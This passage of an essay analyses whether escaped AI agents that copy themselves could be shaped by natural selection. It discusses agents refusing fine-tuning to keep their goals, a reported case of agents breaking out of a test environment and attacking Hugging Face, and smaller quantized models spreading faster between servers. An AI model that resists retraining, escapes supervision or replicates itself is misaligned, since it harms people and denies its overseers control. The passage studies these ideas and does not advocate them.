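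To preserve its goals, an agent must also know which changes would affect them. Present systems do not store goals separately. Whatever goals a model has depend on its weights and prompts, and fine-tuning on one task can alter behaviour on unrelated ones. A cautious agent could refuse all fine-tuning, but it would give up the skills it might have gained. Less cautious lineages might become more capable and leave more copies, and their goals would vary again. Selection could therefore work against the caution that keeps goals fixed.

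Boudry questions whether AI systems have goals of this kind. He argues that their targets are narrow and depend on context, unlike the persistent drives of animals, and he quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's description of systems in which dozens of models each start up briefly for one task. Omohundro's argument hardly applies to such a system, since it has no lasting agent to protect anything. It is less clear how far the argument applies to agents that run for weeks and keep their own notes.

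### What would show selection at work

To show that agents are evolving, an investigator would need evidence that they copy themselves and that an inherited difference predicts which lineages leave more copies. Finding such a difference takes records of each agent's parent, the files it started with and the number of working copies it made. Rana and Singh's lineage records would supply much of this.

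Suppose 200 agents inherit a particular note and leave an average of 1.3 copies each, while 200 agents without it leave 1.0. If the number of copies per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 agents in each group, the same difference would be less than one standard error.

Even the larger sample would not prove that the note was responsible. If all 200 carriers descend from one agent, they may share other features, such as a better tool for finding servers. For a stronger test, researchers could give the note to a random half of the agents in a closed network and see whether those agents and their descendants left more copies.

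The records would also have to show when each change happened. Suppose companies close a security hole, and a month later every surviving agent uses a different method of attack. If a few lineages already used that method and the others died out, selection explains the change. If the agents rewrote their code after their first attempts failed, the change belongs to the transmission term. Dated copies of the agents' files would show directly which of these happened. Luria and Delbrück faced the same question about resistant bacteria, but they had to infer the answer from the numbers of survivors.

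A commenter on Boudry's second essay cited a recent case in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The commenter took this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The attack is evidence that agents can escape supervision, but it would be evidence of natural selection only if some of the agents had inherited features that led them to leave more copies than the rest.

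Selection may favour mundane features, such as small size. In Tierra the only pressure was to copy quickly, and programs became shorter because shorter ones took less time to copy, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Among escaped agents, a model rounded to 4 bits per weight might spread for the same reason. Its 35-gigabyte file would take under five minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection, compared with 19 minutes for the 140-gigabyte original. If sending the file were the slowest step in reproduction, the smaller model could take over even if it were worse at everything else.
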